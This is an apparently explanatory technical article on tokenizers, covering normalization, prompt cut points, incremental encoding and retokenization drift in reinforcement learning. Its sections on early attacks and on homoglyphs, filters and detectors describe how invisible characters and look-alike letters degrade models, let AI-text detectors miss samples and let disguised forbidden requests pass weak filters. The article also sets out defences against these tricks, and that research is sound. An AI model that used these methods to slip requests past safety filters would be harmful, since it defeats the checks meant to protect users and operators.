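A tokenizer's name may not show which normalizer it has. *Tokenizer ablations*, a Hugging Face page about 220 language models trained from scratch to compare tokenizers, identifies the normalizers from the released tokenizer files. Some of these tokenizers have "gpt4o" or "claude" in their names only because they use a pre-tokenizer pattern associated with that model.

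### Two opposite failures

Without normalization, texts that look identical can get different tokens. Someone who retypes a prompt from a screenshot may therefore give the model different input without being able to see the difference. Programs that compare text can also treat identical-looking words as different. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections used by linguists, includes examples of the word "love" written with look-alike characters, which a search for the ordinary spelling would miss.

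Normalization can give different texts the same tokens. Qwen3's tokenizer encodes é written as e plus a combining accent (bytes 65 CC 81) as if it were the single-character é (C3 A9), and decoding returns C3 A9. Nobody can tell from the tokens which form the user sent. If a file name contains the two-character form, a coding assistant could fail to find the file on a system that compares names byte by byte, because it would request the name with the single-character form.

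Stronger normalizers lose more information. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, so both have the same tokens even though 2⁵ equals 32. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* shows the lowercase normalizer turning "Hello World" into "hello world", after which the original capitals cannot be recovered. Even the way a writer encodes accents can hint at a text's language or origin.

No tokenizer can avoid both failures completely, because some different texts look identical. It must either give those texts the same tokens, which loses the difference between them, or give different tokens to texts that a reader can't tell apart. A tokenizer without a normalizer better fits the third meaning of trust in the first section, that different texts give different tokens and decoding recovers the original. Somebody who wants the model to receive what a person sees would prefer a tokenizer with a normalizer.

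### Early attacks on language software

Boucher and colleagues measured how much these characters harm models by attacking eight systems, five with open models and three commercial. The systems translated text, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, found names, or classified emotions. The researchers used four kinds of changes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, direction controls that reorder text, and letters followed by a backspace, which hides the letter on screen. They allowed up to five changes per text. A search program proposed changes, tested them on the system and kept the ones that harmed its output most.

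Every system was vulnerable to at least some of the changes. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. In the test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attackers tried to make the model give a chosen one of three answers. They succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases with five changes, compared with about 33% with none. When the search program received only the model's final answer and not its probabilities, the attack still succeeded in up to 79.6% of cases.

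These results are for an attacker who tries many versions of each sentence. Finding the changes took an average of about seven minutes per sentence in the main translation test. A few stray characters from a web page would probably do much less harm.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suspected that the models had seen such characters in training or that their tokenizers ignored them. The second explanation fits the name and emotion models, which are a BERT model and a smaller relative of it. BERT's usual preprocessing deletes zero-width characters before splitting the text, so they don't change the tokens.

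Older tokenizers replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so many different characters became indistinguishable. Byte-level BPE avoids this, but it may produce token combinations that were rare in the model's training data.

### Newer models and invisible characters

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models with much heavier interference. To discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, they put one, two or three randomly chosen variation selectors after every character. With one selector per character, "the" becomes six tokens, three for the letters and three for the selectors.

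The table shows how often Qwen3-30B solved problems from GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to remove the noise or showed it a worked example of doing so.

| Selectors per character | Thinking | Without thinking | Without thinking, told to clean the text | Without thinking, shown an example |
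|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 94.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 57.5% | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

Results for other models varied widely. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one selector and to 70.6% with three, while Llama models handled the selectors very poorly. Within each family, larger models did better. The newest models tested are from 2025, so current ones may recover more of the text.

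Invisible characters both break words apart and add noise. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave models clean problems with each character as its own token. Qwen3-30B without thinking fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, compared with a drop of about 51 points when they also added one selector per character. For this model, most of the drop came from the noise. Smaller models depended more on whole words. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% on the clean problems split into characters.

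The noise did more harm in longer prompts. With a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B without thinking still solved 93.2% of the clean versions, but only 5.2% of those with one selector per character. Repeating the same selector did much less damage than drawing from all 256, presumably because the model can recognise and ignore a regular pattern.

Adding one visible letter A after every character hurt accuracy more than adding two, leaving it at only 3.2%. The tokenizer had often merged the A with a neighbouring letter, so the model could no longer pick out the original letters as separate tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced every character into its own token, the anomaly disappeared.

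### Homoglyphs, filters and detectors

Homoglyphs cause particular trouble for the smaller models that people use as filters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a 2019 model. The detector recognised all the unaltered samples. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more made no difference.

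The paper attributes this to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's standard tokenizer works on bytes and doesn't need an unknown token. A check for mixed alphabets would easily catch an English text with 60 foreign letters scattered through its words, so the result applies mainly to detectors that lack such a check.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, found that phone networks don't remove these characters either. Invisible characters and homoglyphs both arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and the altered messages looked the same on Android and iOS phones.

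*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that large, popular chatbots could recognise many homoglyphs and restore the original characters. Exceptions included a version of the digit 7 that people read easily but most of the models didn't recognise. The researchers looked specifically for characters the models failed on, so their examples don't show how often such failures occur.

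A weak filter can be more dangerous when the chatbot behind it can read disguised text. If the filter misses a disguised forbidden request that the chatbot can read, the request gets through and still works. Improving only the chatbot would widen this gap. Disguised text tends to break into unusually short tokens, which could serve as a warning sign.

### Normalize, strip, flag or reject

NFC is the mildest defence. It merges only sequences that should look and behave alike, and the Unicode Consortium notes that web standards recommend it for all content. But it does nothing about homoglyphs or invisible characters.

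NFKC also converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but the Unicode Consortium says that programs must not apply it blindly to arbitrary text because it can change the meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25. Applying NFKC before the tokenizer looks for special tokens can also be dangerous, because it could turn a full-width imitation of a special token's string into the real string.

Stripping invisible characters stops more attacks, but some languages need those characters. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium cites a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to look right. Many emoji also use joiners. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner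 and a laptop, and it splits into two emoji without the joiner. Removing tag characters would turn the Scottish flag into a plain black flag.

A more careful program can keep a joiner where the script needs it and remove it elsewhere. The Unicode Consortium defines such contexts for identifiers, allowing a non-joiner, for example, between two letters that would otherwise connect. These rules reduce confusion but don't eliminate it, since most of the sequences they permit in Tamil still look the same with and without the joiner. Variation selectors and tag characters are easier to judge, because three selectors after every English letter, or a long run of tags that doesn't follow a flag emoji, have no ordinary purpose.

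Boucher and colleagues also tried turning each text into an image, reading it with character-recognition software and giving the result to the translation model. This defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But the software also made mistakes on ordinary text, and the translation score for unaltered sentences fell by 6.2%. Such mistakes would be a serious drawback for source code or account numbers, where a single wrong character matters.

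Flagging avoids most of these losses because it doesn't alter what the model receives. A service can copy each message, remove invisible characters and replace look-alikes in the copy, and run its filter on both versions. Mistakes in the cleaned copy then cause at most a false alarm. The service can also show the user any hidden text before the model acts on it. Persian text and emoji reach the model intact, but somebody has to decide what happens to flagged messages.

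Rejection is reasonable for identifiers, such as account, file and tool names, where one name must refer to one thing. Unicode's default profile for secure identifiers has excluded both joiners since version 15.0, though the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that a blanket exclusion makes it impossible to write some common words correctly.

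## How do spaces, line breaks and cut points change the tokens?

Encoding two pieces of text separately and joining the results can give different tokens from encoding the joined text. If tok(X) is the token sequence of a text X, and ‖ means placing one sequence after another, then in general

tok(A) ‖ tok(B) ≠ tok(AB).

In the toy vocabulary, "lo" encodes to [5] and "wer" to [2, 7], which together make [5, 2, 7]. Encoding "lower" whole gives [6, 7], because lo and w are then adjacent and the second merge joins them. Both sequences decode to "lower", so the difference can't be detected by comparing the decoded texts.

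Zhang and Cao give a real example in *TokTier*. One request ends in "pipe", and the next adds "line". Llama 3.1's tokenizer has a single token for "␣pipeline", but encoding the two parts separately gives "␣pipe" and "line". Adding "line" therefore changes the last token of the earlier text, even though the earlier text is the same.

Programs cut text this way when they assemble a prompt from parts, send a prompt that stops mid-word, or reuse old tokens to save time.

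### Which stage moves the boundary

The table shows five cuts under Llama 3.1's rules (⏎ stands for a line break).

| First text | Added text | Encoded separately | Encoded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣pipe | line | ␣pipe, line | ␣pipeline |
| the␣ | cat | the, ␣, cat | the, ␣cat |
| ␣␣␣␣ | return | ␣␣␣␣, return | ␣␣␣, ␣return |
| ; | ⏎ | ;, ⏎ | ;⏎ |
| 12 | 345 | 12, 345 | 123, 45 |

In the first row, the pre-tokenizer puts the whole run of letters into one piece, so BPE can merge across the old cut. In the other rows, the pre-tokenizer's pattern regroups the characters before BPE starts.

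The pattern attaches a space to the word that follows it. A space at the end of a text has no word to join, so it becomes its own token. In a longer run of spaces, the last one joins the next word and the others stay together, so adding the word "return" after four spaces of indentation leaves three together and attaches the fourth to "return".

Punctuation marks take any line breaks that come directly after them into their own piece, which is why the semicolon and the line break end up as one token. The groups of up to three digits start from the left, so a cut inside a number restarts the count. (Counting from the right, as thousands separators do, can help models with arithmetic.)

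The earlier stages can also change old tokens. The added text may begin with an accent that the normalizer combines with the last old letter, or it may complete a special token whose first part the tokenizer had treated as ordinary text.

### Prompts assembled from parts

The same prompt can produce different tokens in training and in use if two programs assemble it differently. Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning models, encodes the parts of a prompt separately and joins the tokens, while servers often join the text before encoding it. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares the two methods on a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, using the word "Ok", a line break and the marker that opens a message. Encoding the parts separately gives [6504, 13, 32001], where 13 is the line break. Encoding the joined text gives [6504, 32001], which omits the line break, probably because an option in Hugging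 Face's library removes white space next to special tokens.

The second example in *Tokenization Gotchas* shows how a leading space can change a token's ID. In a Llama 2 prompt, the opening bracket after the start-of-text marker has ID 518 if the program encodes it separately and 29961 if it encodes the marker and bracket together. Token 518 includes a space because Llama 2's tokenizer adds one at the beginning of a text, and a bracket encoded separately is at the beginning. Both tokens appear as a bare bracket when printed one at a time, but decoding the whole list shows the extra space.

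hamel.dev recommends using Hugging Face's chat templates, which join strings instead of tokens, and decoding the final token list just before it goes to the model. Decoding would have caught both of these errors. It would not catch "␣pipe" and "line" in place of "␣pipeline", which takes a comparison of the IDs.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Cutting a text can cause problems even if no other text is joined to it. A model predicts the next token from the prompt's tokens, so if the prompt ends partway through what would normally be one token, the natural continuation becomes very unlikely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem.

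Given the prompt "natural language processin", with a leading space, Llama 3.2 1B assigned the obvious next letter, g, a probability of only 0.002. In training, the tokenizer had always encoded "␣processing" as one token, so the sequence ␣process, in, g never appeared. The tokens ␣process and in were therefore strong evidence that the next letter was not g. For the full phrase, the model gave the canonical tokens a probability about 30 million times higher than the tokens with the forced cut before g (4.77 × 10⁻⁸ against 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵).

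A prompt that ends in a space has the same problem. Most English words have a token that includes the space before them, and the model can't use those tokens if the prompt already contains that space. This is why people are commonly advised not to end a prompt with a space.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect in an artificial language with two letters, A and B. After an A, the next letter is another A with probability 1 − α. The vocabulary contains AA, A and B, and the tokenizer always merges two neighbouring A's into AA, so the token A is never followed by another A. A perfect model of this language's tokens therefore gives A a probability of zero after the prompt "A", although the correct probability is 1 − α. More training can't correct this, because the model's predictions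 about tokens are already right. Phan and colleagues call the discrepancy tokenization bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) also found it with the longest-match method that WordPiece uses, so it isn't limited to BPE.

The end of an answer can also fall inside a token. After "natural language", Llama 3.2 gave "␣processing" a probability of 0.788 and "␣processin" 0.0000135. But every text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin", so the second string can't be less likely than the first. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one token sequence, which may be far below the probability that the text continues with those letters.

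### Chinese, German and code

English speakers can mostly avoid ending a prompt inside a token by ending it with a complete word and no space, because the pre-tokenizer keeps tokens from crossing a space into the next word. This doesn't work in languages that write words without spaces between them. In Chinese, 是一个 ("is a") can be a single token, so a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops inside it. The same can happen in German compounds. Eigelb ("egg yolk") consists of Ei and gelb, but its tokens can be E, igel and b, so a prompt that ends after Ei stops inside igel. It can also happen in code, where a tokenizer may merge the closing punctuation of "def main():" into one token.

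Xu and colleagues tested seven tokenizers to see how often a word or punctuation mark ends inside a token. They used 1,000 Wikipedia entries in each language and 200 code snippets in each of six programming languages. In Chinese, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. In German, the rate was 3% to 8% for five of the tokenizers but about 37% for those of Llama 3 and Hunyuan. In code, more than half of the punctuation marks ended inside a longer token, except with Gemma's tokenizer, where the share was 16% to 33%. Having more Chinese tokens didn't lower the rate in Chinese. Hunyuan has 45,131 and Llama 3 has 4,301, but their rates were almost the same.

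To measure the harm, the researchers asked models to repeat a given text and supplied the beginning of the answer. In one version the beginning stopped at a word or punctuation boundary inside a token, and in the other they cut it back to the previous token boundary. Every model did at least 60 percentage points worse with the cut token. Some answers contained an extra space or left out a character, and others replaced the missing words with an equivalent phrase. Qwen3-32B gave the correct next token an average of roughly 700 to 1,900 times less probability, if the reported logarithms are natural ones. (The paper mentions both three and four orders of magnitude, and these averages support three.)

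Larger models within a family did no better and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models fit the tokenizer's patterns more closely and so assign even lower probability to token sequences it would not produce.

The test prompts were all chosen to stop inside a token, so the results don't mean that models fail on most Chinese prompts. The problem also rarely affects chatbots, because special tokens separate the user's message from the answer. It matters more for code completion, where a programmer may pause anywhere, and for programs that write the first words of the model's answer. Newer tokenizers with tokens that span several words could cause the problem in ordinary English prompts too.

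### Repairing the end of a prompt

Token healing removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate new tokens that must begin with the removed text. It became known in 2023 through Guidance, a library for controlling language models. The method works if the natural token starts where the removed one did. But with "␣processin", it removes only "in". The model still receives ␣process and can't generate the single token ␣processing, so the program would have to remove both tokens. In general, the number of tokens to remove is not known in advance.

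Exact methods consider every token sequence that could underlie the prompt. Phan and colleagues call these sequences cover encodings. A cover encoding is a sequence that the tokenizer could really produce, that decodes to a text beginning with the prompt, and whose last token starts inside the prompt but may run past its end. The probability that a text begins with the prompt x is the sum of their probabilities:

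P(x) = Σ P(t), for all cover encodings t of x.

In the toy vocabulary, the prompt "lo" has two cover encodings, [lo] and [low]. The sequence [l, o] doesn't count, because the tokenizer would merge it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2% to lo as the first token and 6% to low. Then the text begins with the letters "lo" 8% of the time, and the next letter is w in 75% of those cases (6 out of 8). An ordinary program would give the model the token lo, after which w has a probability of zero, because the tokenizer never leaves lo and w side by side.

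The algorithm finds the cover encodings by working backwards from the end of the prompt. For each possible ending, it lists the vocabulary entries that start with that ending, encodes the rest of the prompt normally, and keeps the combination if the tokenizer could have produced it. For a prompt of n bytes and a longest token of ℓ bytes, this takes at most n × ℓ runs of the model. It usually takes far fewer, because many of the sequences share their beginnings.

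Phan and colleagues report that their method gives an 18% improvement on tests in which a model fills a gap in code, and that it does better than token healing. The method is exact if the model gives no probability to token sequences the tokenizer can't produce. Trained models give these sequences a little probability, which the method sets to zero.

Vieira and colleagues developed another exact method, which converts token models into models over characters. Hayase and colleagues proposed ByteSampler in 2025. It arranges the possible token sequences in a tree, picks a path through the tree according to the model's probabilities, and then continues as usual. Xu and colleagues compared ByteSampler with token healing on Qwen3-32B:

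| Correct continuations | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends at a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Prompt ends inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Same prompt with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Same prompt with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra model runs for ByteSampler | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

ByteSampler can score higher than prompts that end at a token boundary because its prompt is longer and reveals more of the answer. The repair takes only about one extra model run per prompt. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on ByteSampler, and copying a text is an easy task, so the perfect scores show little more than that the method fixes the problem of prompts that end inside a token.

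A developer could also train the model on varied tokenizations. While training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks, but it hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect. Xu and colleagues recommend training with ordinary tokenization and repairing the prompt when the model is in use.

### Reusing old tokens

A coding agent works through a programming task step by step and sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. In the 153,951 calls that Zhang and Cao analysed for *TokTier*, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a context of roughly 100,000 tokens. The Hugging Face tokenizer with Qwen3's files takes almost a tenth of a second to encode 100,000 tokens from the beginning, so servers have a reason to keep the old tokens and encode only the new text.

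The "pipeline" example shows that a server can't just append the new tokens to the old ones. It could re-encode the last few hundred old characters together with the new text, but no fixed number of characters is always enough. Suppose the old text ends in a 1,000-digit number and the server goes back 512 characters, to digit 489. In the full text, the digits are grouped in threes from digit 1, so one group covers digits 487 to 489. The server's groups start at digits 489, 492 and 495, and they stay misaligned with the original groups until the number ends. A longer overlap would fail in the same way on a long enough number. If all the digits are sevens, both lists also repeat the same token, so a program that compared only token IDs would wrongly conclude that the groups line up.

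Zhang and Cao found a counterexample for every fixed look-ahead limit they tried. Earlier theoretical work showed that a limited look-ahead is enough to apply the merges of any given BPE vocabulary, but that result does not cover the normalizer, the special tokens or the pre-tokenizer.

The 78 wrong results from fastokens described earlier came from an unchecked join, and each time fastokens had split a run of white space that the reference keeps whole. In separate tests on a live server, the token count was wrong in 15 of 24 trials with plain text but in none of the six with chat messages. A chat template puts special tokens between messages, and a run of white space can't normally continue across them.

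Wrong IDs also waste computing time. Servers store the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and look them up by token ID, so they can't reuse the results for anything after a wrong ID.

LoPT (Shao et al., 2026) splits a long text into overlapping chunks so that several processor cores can encode it at once. It joins two chunks where their tokens cover the same characters, without comparing the token IDs. According to the published theorem, the result is exact if the matching stretch is longer than the longest token in the vocabulary.

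Since LoPT's code isn't public, Zhang and Cao rebuilt it from the paper for *Delta Tokenizer* and tested it on long Chinese texts. With the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, 30 of 21,789 encodings were wrong. One error involved the characters 命数. In UTF-8, 命 is the bytes 229, 145 and 189. It was the last character of its chunk, so the tokenizer encoded all three bytes as one token. In the full text, the tokenizer puts only the first two bytes in one token and joins the third to 数. LoPT's rule treated the two tokens as equal because both cover the character 命. The merged output therefore contained byte 189 twice, and decoding it produced a stray error symbol between the two characters.

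Most of the faulty joins satisfied the theorem's length condition, so the theorem as published is wrong for tokens that contain parts of characters. Comparing IDs as well as positions removed all 30 errors. Shao and colleagues report perfect accuracy on the same texts, so their program may compare more than their paper describes.

### Joining at a stable boundary

*TokTier* and *Delta Tokenizer* use an overlap only to find a possible place to join, then check separately whether that place is safe. The check relies on stable boundaries, which are pairs of neighbouring characters that the pre-tokenizer always separates, whatever the surrounding text. Examples include a letter followed by a digit and a letter followed by a space. A space followed by a letter isn't stable, because the space usually joins the word. A letter followed by an apostrophe isn't stable either, because the apostrophe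 may belong to a contraction, and neither is punctuation followed by a line break.

When a request arrives, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It confirms that the new request begins with exactly the stored text.
2. It takes the last 512 characters of the stored text, adds the new text, and encodes this window.
3. It looks for an unbroken run of tokens that agree with the stored ones in both ID and position. *Delta Tokenizer* also compares the order of tokens that share a character, and it skips the first tokens in the window, because the window may start in the middle of a word.
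4. It accepts the run only if it has at least two tokens, covers more characters than the longest possible token (128 for Llama 3.1), and contains a stable boundary.
5. It keeps the stored tokens up to the end of the run and takes the rest from the window.
6. If no run qualifies, it doubles the window, up to five times, and then hands the work to the reference tokenizer.

Suppose the stored text ends in "of the pipe" and the new text is "line". The stored tokens are ␣of, ␣the, ␣pipe, and the window gives ␣of, ␣the, ␣pipeline. The first two agree, and there is a stable boundary between the f and the space. The program keeps ␣of and ␣the and takes ␣pipeline from the window. (In practice the run would have to be longer.)

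The stable boundary makes the result exact. The new text can't affect the pieces before the boundary, and the window's artificial start can't affect the pieces after it. BPE works inside each piece separately, so the tokens on both sides match those from tokenizing the full text. *Delta Tokenizer* keeps the length condition only as an extra safety margin.

In recorded conversations with coding agents, 56,049 of 56,052 additions joined at the first window. The other three needed the window doubled once, and none went to the reference tokenizer. This is unsurprising because most passages of a few hundred characters contain a letter followed by a space. With 100,000 tokens of context, an update takes about 2 milliseconds instead of 93 to 99. Someone could write text with no stable boundary, such as a very long number, but that would only slow the server down, because a failed check never leads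 to wrong tokens.

Zhang and Cao also replayed 610 agent conversations turn by turn, making 323,680 comparisons, and found no differences from the reference. For *TokTier*, they tried 15,000 mid-text edits designed to break the method and again found no errors. They wrote both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Their proof covers the method but not every line of the program, and it applies only to tokenizers whose rules they have checked. Of the 17 tokenizer families they examined for *TokTier*, two didn't qualify, one because its normalizer removes the white space that the method needs.

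*Delta Tokenizer* also uses stable boundaries to divide a new text among several cores. The chunks don't overlap, so nothing has to be matched afterwards, and on eight or sixteen cores the method was 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast as the rebuilt LoPT. Each cut must also avoid special-token strings and remain a boundary after normalization. A cut between the Devanagari letter क़ and a slash fails the last condition. Cutting between a letter and punctuation is normally safe, but NFC splits this letter into a base letter and a dot below it, and Qwen3's pre-tokenizer then puts the dot and the slash in the same piece.

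## Do tokens survive being turned into text and back?

A round trip can start from text or from tokens, and the two kinds fail for different reasons. Encoding a text x and decoding the result, written dec(enc(x)), returns x if no stage discards information. Decoding a token sequence t and encoding the resulting text, written enc(dec(t)), returns t only if t is the canonical tokenization of that text. A tokenizer can therefore recover every text perfectly and still change many token sequences, such as the toy tokenizer's lo + w + er.

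### From text to tokens and back to text

A byte-level BPE tokenizer without a normalizer keeps every byte of the text. Other tokenizers lose some of the text, and decoding software can corrupt it further.

| Cause | Original text | Text after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| NFC normalizer (Qwen3) | e + accent | é |
| Unknown token (BERT) | a llama emoji | a placeholder for "unknown" |
| Clean-up of spaces (Transformers) | cp notes.txt . | cp notes.txt. |
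| Output that stops inside a character | 誕 | � |

Some normalizers also use a character that can appear in ordinary text as a code for something else. Gemma 3's tokenizer, described in Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, replaces every space with the symbol ▁ when encoding and every ▁ with a space when decoding, so any ▁ in the original text comes back as a space.

A decoder can't recover the character behind an unknown token. Gemma avoids unknown tokens by falling back on tokens for single bytes.

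The Transformers library's clean-up of spaces dates from BERT, whose tokenizer separates punctuation from words without recording whether there was a space between them. The decoder puts spaces between words and punctuation, and the library then removes the ones that look wrong, for example by replacing " ." with ".". In BPE, the space is part of a token, so the clean-up deletes spaces that the writer or the model put there. For example, it changes "cp notes.txt .", which copies a file into the current folder, to "cp notes.txt.", which fails because it has no destination.

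Llama 3 had this problem because the program that converted its tokenizer for Transformers switched the clean-up on. According to SemanticDiff's *fix: set clean_up_tokenization_spaces=False in Llama 3 tokenizer conversion*, a record of the correction, this "silently" corrupted decoded text, while Llama 2 and Llama 4 had the setting off. Correcting the converter doesn't repair tokenizer files that people already have, so in 2026 the library's developers made Transformers skip the clean-up for all BPE tokenizers, even if it is switched on in the settings. Users who depend on the old behaviour can restore it with a flag named, according to SemanticDiff, clean_up_tokenization_spaces_even_though_its_wrong_for_bpe. As a result, two versions of the library can decode the same tokens to different texts.

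The last row of the table covers tokens that hold part of a character, such as the two that GPT-4o's encoding uses for 誕. If a length limit stops the model after the first one, the decoder has two bytes (E8 AA) that don't form a character, and it usually prints the replacement character �, whose own bytes are EF BF BD. Comparing the decoded text before and after re-encoding won't reveal the loss, because both versions contain �. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) found three such endings in 24,576 model outputs and had to compare bytes to detect them.

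### From tokens to text and back to tokens

The word "The" has two gaps between its letters, and a tokenization can split the word at either, both, or neither, which gives four possibilities: The, T + he, Th + e, and T + h + e. All four exist if the vocabulary contains every substring of the word. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, or 512 for a ten-letter word and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a sentence of 100 characters. Real vocabularies contain only some of the substrings, which is why "lower" had only six of sixteen possible tokenizations in the toy vocabulary.

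A model can produce a non-canonical tokenization because it generates text one token at a time. Suppose it has just picked `T`, perhaps because "T-shirt" was a plausible continuation. In training, `he` almost never followed `T`, because the encoder would have produced `The`. But the model still gives `he` a small probability, and if the random draw selects it, the output is `T` + `he`. Ordinary sampling software doesn't check whether the encoder could have produced the sequence so far. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, an article by a Microsoft Research team, gives the example of a model writing `H` + `AVING` where the encoder would produce `HAV` + `ING`.

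A faulty encoder can have the same effect on a perfectly ordinary token. Llama 3's token 112328 decodes to "␣Arthropoda". A user reported on GitHub that version 0.19.0 of Hugging Face's tokenizers library encoded this text as three tokens, while version 0.19.1 returned the original one. (The likely explanation is the ignore_merges setting from the second section, which lets the encoder use a whole-word entry that the merges can't build.)

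Dong and Qin measured how often models generate non-canonical tokenizations. They had four models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings, then re-encoded the text of every answer and compared the result with the tokens the model had generated. The settings were three-digit addition, GSM8K problems with a chat template, and GSM8K problems without one. The table gives the share of answers whose tokens changed.

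| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The smallest model accounts for 193 of the 219 affected answers. It is also the oldest of the three Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training. Affected answers had only 2.6 changed tokens on average, and the changes didn't exceed 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. In 201 of the 274 places where tokens changed, re-encoding merged tokens that the model had produced separately. It moved a token boundary in 65 places, as with H + AVING, and split a token in 8.

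These answers were limited to 200 tokens. If the deviations occurred independently, an answer 50 times as long would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one at the highest rate in the table, and about a 2% chance at a rate of 0.05%. Agents often write that much in one task, so the share of affected outputs is hard to interpret without knowing how long the outputs were.

### Training on tokens the model never produced

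The difference matters most in reinforcement learning. The common form for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. In the simplest version, the quantity that training increases for one attempt is

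A × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where A is positive for an attempt that scored above average and negative for one below it.

If the trainer receives only the text, it has to encode it again. Suppose the model wrote the tokens T + he, and the trainer encodes the text as the single token The. The sum then contains the probability of The, a token the model did not choose, instead of the probabilities of T and of he after T. All later tokens also have a slightly different context. The text and the reward are unchanged, so no error message appears. Engineers call this retokenization drift.

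Agents make this drift more likely because software re-encodes their answers at every step. It decodes each answer, looks for a tool call (such as a request to run a command or a search), runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and encodes the whole conversation for the next step. The vLLM article lists two causes of drift in agents besides non-canonical output. First, the software may turn a tool call into a data object and write it out again with different spacing, or even correct the model's mistakes in it. Training then can't discourage those mistakes, because they are missing from its data. Second, the programs that run and train the model may use different chat templates.

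Both of these causes usually change the text as well as its tokens. When Dong and Qin re-applied chat templates to six sample conversations, the text stayed the same in two. Rewriting nine tool calls with sorted keys or tighter spacing changed the text of all nine. Joining a tool's output to the model's text rarely changed the tokens. In worked GSM8K solutions with calculator results, encoding the two together gave different tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because an equals sign merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it.

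vLLM's article blames drift for unstable training, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) warns that it makes the training signal "completely unreliable". Neither article supports this with measurements.

### How far re-encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin tested how sensitive a single training update is to the choice of tokens. Starting from one copy of a model, they computed three updates:

1. one on a batch of eight attempts, with the tokens that the model had produced;
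2. one on the same attempts, with the same text and rewards, but with some tokens split in two, such as The into T + he;
3. one on a different batch of eight attempts at the same task, with no tokens split.

An update is a long list of changes to the model's parameters, so the distance between two updates can be measured. The researchers scaled each distance by dividing it by the average size of the two updates. The ratio R is the scaled distance between the first and second updates divided by the scaled distance between the first and third. R is 0 if splitting tokens did not change the update, and 1 if it changed the update as much as using different data would.

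With Qwen2.5-0.5B and three-digit addition, splitting one randomly chosen token per attempt, or about one in 25, gave R = 0.556, meaning that the update moved more than half as far as it did with a different batch, even though the text was identical. Splitting about a third of the tokens raised R to 0.945. Splitting the earliest token that could be split gave 0.715, compared with 0.433 for the latest. Training all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511.

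Dong and Qin found that these shifts partly shared a direction. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out over many batches. On a scale where 0 means no shared direction and 1 means identical shifts, the score was 0.145 with a third of the tokens split, compared with about 0.01 for the shifts from changing the batch. Dong and Qin measured this at individual points in training, so it is unclear whether the direction persists long enough for the shifts to add up.

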